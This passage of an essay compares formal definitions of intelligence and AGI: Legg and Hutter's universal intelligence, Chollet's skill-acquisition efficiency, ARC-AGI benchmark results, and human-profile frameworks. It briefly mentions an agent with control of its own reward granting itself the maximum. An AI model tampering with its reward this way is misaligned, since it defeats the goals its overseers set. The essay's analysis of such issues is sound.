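There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

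Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A string recording a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because short programs are too few to print more than a tiny fraction of the strings of that length. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

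Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). An agent's *universal intelligence*, written Υ, is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

A complex environment can be easy, since it might give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity to favour agents that assume the world is simple until they learn otherwise.

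That assumption can fail in a particular case. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player would say yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Such luck adds little to the weighted sum, because a game with a special rule for round thirteen generally takes a longer program to describe than one without it.

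IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

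### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, serves as the language. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, and agent B does the reverse. Switching to a second reference machine swaps the description lengths of the first and third environments.

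| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First machine** | K = 1, weight 0.5 | K = 2, weight 0.25 | K = 3, weight 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **Second machine** | K = 3, weight 0.125 | K = 2, weight 0.25 | K = 1, weight 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

B overtakes A although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Any reference machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every description. These bits hardly affect the complexity of a very long string, but c extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, and in the example two bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change, but they expect the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference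 to highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. For an AIXI built for one reference machine, there is an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. All the other environments keep their relative weights but lose a factor of 1,000, which is equivalent to making each one's program only about ten bits longer. AIXI can therefore fall from the highest score to near the lowest even when a short program translates between the two machines.

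They also proved that any agent a computer can run will score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Even an agent that does nothing can score highest if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that stops giving rewards as soon as the agent does something. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no solution. One could require short translations to and from an agreed machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

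No agent counts as more intelligent than any other if the definition drops weights and instead requires the more intelligent agent to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that, for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards one of them at the point where they diverge and gives the other nothing from then on.

A more promising defence is to let agents practise. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect very powerful agents to score well on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments first. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI should learn from practice to avoid its usual first action. Weaker agents might learn much less, so their ranking could still depend on the machine.

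### A behavioural measure

The formula describes an agent only by the probability of each action after each possible history, so two agents with the same probabilities have the same score, whatever happens inside them. Universal intelligence is therefore behavioural in form, although the word "ability" in the informal definition makes it sound like a capacity.

Defining intelligence as success differs from defining it as capacity when an agent could do well but doesn't. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest. The twin has to predict its environment as well as AIXI does, yet it gets the lowest possible score. Under a capacity definition, the two would be equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say this intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical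 consequence. This argument doesn't work for the twin, because its failures would be much too consistent to be accidental.

A lookup table like Block's could also score highly. Suppose each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, a common way to discount the future. Rewards after the hundredth step then make up 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the possible total. A table of AIXI's first hundred actions, with an entry for every history that might arise, would score within 0.006 of AIXI's score whatever it did afterwards. Leike and Hutter use a table of this kind to prove that a computable agent can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. If the environment could send only four signals at each step, the table would need more than 10⁵⁹ entries. Nobody would know how to fill them in either, because no program can calculate AIXI's choices in general.

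Block would say such a table refutes the definition. Legg and Hutter accept the result and call their approach "unabashedly functional". They want to build powerful machines, so they do not care whether a machine succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

They reject definitions that mention limited resources, such as Wang's, for the same reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed does affect the score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns, but universal intelligence doesn't single out speed as the AI researcher François Chollet's definition does.

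### Algorithmic IQ

No program can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest that produces some result requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of these run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random, roughly, if it has no regularity that would allow a program to compress it. No finite set of tests can establish this. But if they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather have a sound definition and imperfect tests, the opposite of what a strict operationalist wants.

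Legg and Veness built such a test and called its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs from random bits and use each one as an environment. A given program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ) of being generated, so simple environments appear more often and nobody has to calculate K. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

Their reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added that produces a random symbol. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and a random bit in each program determines whether their sign is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

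The test used 10,000 sampled programs for most agents. With 100,000 interactions in each environment, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent came last, behind an agent that tracks only the average reward for each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that also takes observations into account, ranked above both, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI lost its advantage in shorter trials because it learns slowly, so the ranking depends on the length of the test as well as the reference machine.

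The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details such as the number of symbols on the machine's tape. They acknowledge that BF was the only reference machine they tried, but are somewhat encouraged that it was also the first. This is reasonable evidence that a simple machine can rank simple learners sensibly, but it doesn't show how people would rank.

Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness mention a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. They suspect that the environments, which had at most nine states and random patterns, suited algorithms better than people. IQ tests are designed for people, but *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011)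 recounts that simple programs written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003 did about as well as people on them.

If people really do no better than Q-learning on a faithful approximation of universal intelligence, the definition fails Carnap's requirement of similarity, because it does not fit the clearest examples of intelligence we have. As a possible remedy, Legg and Veness suggest a more complex reference machine, which could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, or even match the probability of each challenge in the real world. This would probably suit people better, but someone would have to decide which challenges people and machines are likely to face, and the definition was supposed to avoid such decisions.

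### Can a reward stand for every goal?

Legg and Veness say that practically any problem fits the reward framework, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. Chess fits easily because the environment can give a reward of 1 for a win. For the novel, the environment would need a program that judges novels as a prize jury would. The framework can therefore represent a goal only after someone has specified exactly what counts as success, and for many human goals that is the hardest part.

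Some goals also cannot be converted exactly into a single total. A nurse might want to finish early but refuse to accept any additional risk to a patient, however small, to do so. If finishing early adds anything to the expected reward, it will outweigh a sufficiently small increase in risk. If it adds nothing, the nurse has no reason to choose the quicker of two equally safe procedures. A defender can reply that a very small bonus for speed comes close enough, and that real nurses do accept tiny risks. Such a bonus may be adequate for testing, but the reward then only approximates the goal.

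Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that rewards don't come from the universe. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside us. Yet if an agent had complete control of its own reward, it could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they treat this system as part of the environment. This works in a test, where the examiner controls the reward.

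Using rewards instead of instructions also has a drawback, which Legg and Hutter note from research on animals. The agent has to find out what the task is as well as do it, so a low score might mean only that it was slow to discover what the examiner wanted.

### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that whether a system is general depends on the family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up (the task distribution), how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. Anyone who claims that a system is an AGI therefore has to specify all four. One of Majumdar's requirements is breadth, which means that the system reaches a set standard on all but a small fraction of tasks drawn from the specified distribution. Any system that handles some tasks but not others will meet this requirement under one distribution and fail it under another.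 Requiring success under every distribution doesn't solve the problem, because one of those distributions contains only the system's worst task.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If a system is allowed to fail on up to 5% of tasks and fails on 1%, shifting 4% of the probability to tasks it can't do raises its failure rate to at most 5%, so it still counts as general. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify a system only if it already fails at the maximum permitted rate.

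Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a distribution, the weights 2^(−K). It has to, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite the theorem by pointing out that they don't weight environments equally. Their measure is therefore universal only if their weights are special in some way, and Leike and Hutter's results make that hard to defend while the choice of reference machine remains open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the definition for any class of environments and any set of weights, so the most intelligent agent is whichever one is optimal for the chosen weights.

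Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks. This requirement is too strict if it means giving a formal list of tasks every time. "Tall" is also relative to a comparison group, but people understand a prediction that a child will be tall for her class. Similarly, a prediction that AI systems will be able to do most of today's office jobs specifies the tasks well enough for people to argue about it, even if they would need more detail to settle borderline cases.

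Testers who can't agree on the weights can still check whether their disagreement changes the ranking. In the example with three environments, B leads whenever the second and third together have more weight than the first. If the testers all accept that condition, they will agree on the ranking even if they choose different weights.

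## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent collects, whatever weights testers choose. An agent that works out a game from a few moves can score about the same as one whose programmers supplied the winning strategy. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks only the agent that worked out the game has shown intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

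### How to buy a skill

A developer can make a program good at a board game by writing expert strategies into it or having it practise for millions of games. Chollet argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can get a program to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. We can infer little from that skill about how the program would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. We can infer more from a person's skill at chess, because a person has to learn chess with the same mind they use for everything else.

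Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and the first contest to solve them illustrated his argument. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, 913 teams entered the contest in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, so the programmers supplied much of the insight.

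Skill that comes from extensive training data or built-in knowledge can still be useful. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays has little reason to care how many X-rays the program trained on. Chollet argues only that skill gained this way does not show that the program is intelligent.

### The parts of Chollet's definition

Chollet measures efficiency over a *scope* of tasks, which someone has to choose. He favours tasks that matter to people over Legg and Hutter's set of all computable environments. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning a task, whether from evolution or a programmer. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the solution needed in the final test goes beyond what would be enough during practice. If a system practises single-digit sums and the test repeats them,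 it can pass by memorising the answers, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. The difficulty would be higher if the test used three-digit sums instead.

In simplified notation, a system's intelligence is

I = average of w × GD / (P + E), over all tasks in the scope

Here P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty, and w reflects how much the task matters and how much skill it demands. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that would bring the system to that skill level.

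Chollet expresses priors (P), experience (E) and generalisation difficulty (GD) relative to the amount of information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. P and GD range from 0 to 1. E has no upper limit, because information that a system fails to retain counts again the next time it comes up.

Suppose programs A and B learn a card game and end up winning equally often in a tournament whose rules differ a little from those they practised with. Each began with a tenth of the information it needed. A goes through the practice material once, while B goes through it a hundred times and retains little each time. A third program, C, wins just as often, but its programmers had already written in the whole tournament strategy, so practice tells it nothing. With invented numbers, and w = 1:

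| Program | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, slow learner | 0.1 | 24.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| C, strategy built in | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A counts as fifty times as intelligent as B, although their tournament results are the same. C's score is odd, because C beats B without having learned anything. Built-in knowledge can add at most 1 to the denominator, while B's repetitions can add any amount. A wide scope reduces this problem, since programmers can build the solution to one card game into a program but not the solutions to thousands of tasks they have never seen.

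Chollet's definition depends on what a system knew at the start and how it learned the rest, so it isn't behavioural. It can therefore distinguish a learner from a lookup table that gives the same answers, as Block wanted.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. Even a rough estimate for a large language model would require knowing what it had already learned about each task in training, and the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data. No one appears to have computed the full measure for any of these models.

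### Adapting when knowledge and resources run short

Wang also puts learning at the centre, defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means a system with finite memory and processing power that must respond in real time and accept tasks its designers did not foresee. Such a system can't wait for complete information or try every possibility, so it must rely on what it has learned so far. A sorting program is not intelligent in this sense, because it already has a complete method and takes whatever time the method needs.

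Chollet's formula counts information but not computation, so a system that learns from ten examples in a year of computing gets the same score as one that learns from them in a second. Wang would treat that difference as essential. But Chollet specifies which quantities to compare, whereas Wang's phrase gives no way to calculate how intelligent a system is.

In one of the replies to Wang that the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published in 2020, the computer scientist Peter Stone called for a broader definition of AI. Wang's definition seems to exclude much of what AI researchers build, such as a route planner that has a complete map and plenty of time. But Wang can reply that a broad definition suits the field as a whole, while his own is a working definition meant to give a research project its goal.

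Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's objection, that success at tasks should count for more, is harder to answer. A program that revises its beliefs after every mistake, within tight limits of time and memory, is adapting, but few people would call it intelligent if it hardly ever solved anything. Chollet's formula partly meets this objection because it counts only learning that reaches a stated level of skill.

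### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Since Chollet couldn't measure priors and experience directly, he tried to design a test in which neither would give anyone much of an advantage. Each puzzle in this test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, up from 30 on ARC-AGI-1.

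The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. By September 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6 at 95.0%, and in November it listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

ARC Prize doubts that efficient learning explains all of this rise. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model is less likely to meet one that differs much from what it has seen. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC data, perhaps by accident. The test shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

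ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. ARC Prize made 135 games and published 25. The rest are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so that practice on the public games helps less.

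The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as probably too similar. They accepted a level only if random moves solved it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed occasional lucky wins on the easy first levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test, which does not show that a typical person can solve them all.

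### Counting actions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. The score depends on how many actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, because a player who hasn't worked out the rules wastes moves. If h is the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and a is the number the AI system took, the system's score for that level is

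(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the maximum too, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, gives it as 1.15.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a system finishes only the first three levels, matching the human baseline on the first and third and taking twice as many actions on the second. Its score is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3) / 15, or 30%. A system that finished all five levels but took 83% more actions than the human baseline on each would also score about 30%. The total alone doesn't show whether a system is failing to solve levels or taking more actions to solve them.

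The standard for "human level" has become easier to meet since ARC-AGI-3 launched. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a baseline set by the second-best of ten players, with no extra credit for beating it. ARC Prize now uses the median among the players who finished.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can compute for any length of time between them. The score measures how much a system learns from each move but leaves out the limits on computing time that matter in Wang's definition.

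### Scores during 2026

The table gives the main results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The 38.3% is an exception because OpenAI obtained it itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month | Model | Standard harness, or the official one before it | Harness that preserves reasoning |
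|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI described its improvement with GPT-5.6 Sol as a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%. OpenAI must have started from a different baseline, so the two figures in that row are not directly comparable.

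### Why Astra has two scores

With the Standard harness, Astra retains only what it wrote down in earlier turns, whereas the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and lets it build on earlier work.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move. With the adapter this hardly mattered, and scores ranged from 96.7% at the "none" setting to 99.9% at "high". With the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max", but was 35.2% at "none". Perhaps Astra reasoned more in its visible replies when it had no hidden reasoning, and the harness preserved those replies.

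If "none" means no hidden reasoning, preserving that reasoning can't explain why the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% at that setting. Better access to the earlier conversation probably explains much of the difference.

Astra's 62.7% score measures how well it learns a game when it also has to decide what to write down, while the 99.9% score measures how well it learns with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Neither harness supplies advice about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out a harness designed for the benchmark. One such harness, built by researchers who had seen a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra succeeded on practically all the private games, so the adapter can't depend on tricks of that kind.

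The 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but it did not test people without that memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, although it handicaps models designed to rely on stored reasoning. The choice can reverse a ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness but has a lower best score.

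### What the near-perfect scores show

Astra learned these games efficiently by the test's measure. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models worked out how a game operated, they generally played about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Since the games were private, Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions.

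These figures cover only what Astra learned during the games. In Chollet's formula, they help measure E but provide little information about P. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, the formula would give it a lower intelligence for the same score. Astra's computation was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human players received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

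Some evidence suggests that developers prepared models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games but can't tell what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's high score to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since training on puzzle games might improve reasoning mainly in puzzle games.

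ARC Prize's contest shows that a system designed for ARC-AGI-3 can do well without being broadly capable. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that contestants' systems run offline, with one graphics processor and nine hours. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The contest uses different private games, so this score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

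The test may also measure perception as well as learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. People see a picture, while a model may receive the grid as thousands of numbers. If models were struggling to read the grid, some of the rise in scores during 2026 reflects better perception. ARC Prize took the opposite view when it launched the test, because Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one game using the same format and a specially designed harness. That score shows the game can be solved in this format, but the harness may have helped the model interpret the grid as well as plan.

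The scoring rule can also make progress look more sudden than it is. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing would earn only 4%. A model that improves from five times the human number to three, then two, then one would score 4%, 11%, 25% and 100%. However, a model still can't score 99.9% unless it finishes nearly every level at close to human efficiency or better.

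Preparation is therefore the harder explanation to rule out. Outside researchers can't easily investigate it because the companies don't disclose what they trained on and, as *Schema* (2026) notes, researchers generally have access only to the 25 public games. ARC Prize considers Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". However, it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the world.

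A new format is a better check, because a model released before anyone outside ARC Prize has seen the format can't have trained for it. When ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Even allowing for a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, its skill at the older puzzles had carried over poorly. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If models that already exist learn those tasks as efficiently as people do, preparation for the format won't explain their efficiency.

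## General intelligence as a profile of human cognitive abilities

Several groups of researchers define AGI by a range of human cognitive abilities, because people can do more than learn an unfamiliar game quickly. People also remember what happened yesterday, follow a conversation in a noisy room and notice when they don't know something. The researchers compare a system with people on each ability, and the resulting profile may be high for some abilities and very low for others.

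### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate systems on two scales. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They illustrate the levels with systems that do only one kind of task.

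| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
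| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A system is a "Competent AGI" if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals reached that percentile for short essays and simple programs but not for most other tasks, so they classed these systems as "Emerging AGI". According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of their paper still put the best systems at the "Emerging" level.

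Morris and colleagues want AGI to be defined by "capabilities, not processes". They don't require an AGI to be conscious, think as people do or have a body, but they do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also rate systems on potential instead of deployment, so a system that could do a job counts even if the law prevents anyone from using it.

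The paper deliberately leaves out a list of tasks. It also doesn't fix the share of tasks a system must pass, which Morris and colleagues expect to be very high but probably below 100%. It divides performance into several levels but classifies systems only as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels too. Without a list of tasks, the framework is easier to use against a claim of AGI than for one, since a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

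### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of the abilities involved on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests given to people individually now draw on it.

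The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0% | 7% |
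| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
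| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The score for each broad ability is the sum of scores for narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), working out what other people know (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). GPT-5 received full marks for three of these, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time but may arrive at different scores. Their example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and are told only whether each choice was right. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted about 83% of cards correctly in an easy version and worked out six rules.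 That is a good result, because a player can discover a rule change only by making a mistake. GPT-5's zero for adaptation, which lowered its total by only one point, may therefore reflect the version of the test or the model's settings.

The scores are also out of date. An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the published scores. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025 and can't be used to judge GPT-6 Astra. Todd expected GPT-5.4, an intermediate model, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

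GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of available marks it earned. It doesn't mean that the model outperformed 57% of people. The score also doesn't help predict when developers will reach AGI, because the remaining marks may be much harder to earn.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier measures, including this one, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

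- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the basic ones together. They leave speed off the list and recommend measuring it separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

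The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent body should check them. They should also vary in format and in difficulty for people. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

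The paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are inadequate, and are working with academics on new ones. Parts of a human-style profile have been measured on real models. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports percentile scores on a standard adult IQ test for several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But those models are now old, and their main scores cover only verbal comprehension, working memory and perceptual reasoning.

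### Which people?

Whether a system counts as "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd supports this choice, arguing that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting because employers don't hire at random.

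The group of skilled adults changes with every task, however. A contract lawyer may be above the median for lawyers but unable to translate Finnish or plan a chemical synthesis. If the list of tasks consists mainly of specialised ones like these, no person performs at the Competent level on most of them. If it consists of everyday tasks such as reading a timetable, nearly every adult has the skill and many people would reach that level on most of them. An ordinary person's rating therefore depends on which tasks are on the list, which Morris and colleagues left open.

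Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half the people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would be.

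The standard in *A Definition of AGI* is also higher than its wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a college degree. If these standards defined intelligence itself, they would violate Wang's rule that such a definition should not exclude the average person. They are more reasonable as definitions of AGI, because a machine that replaces or competes with many different people needs a wider range of abilities than any one of them.

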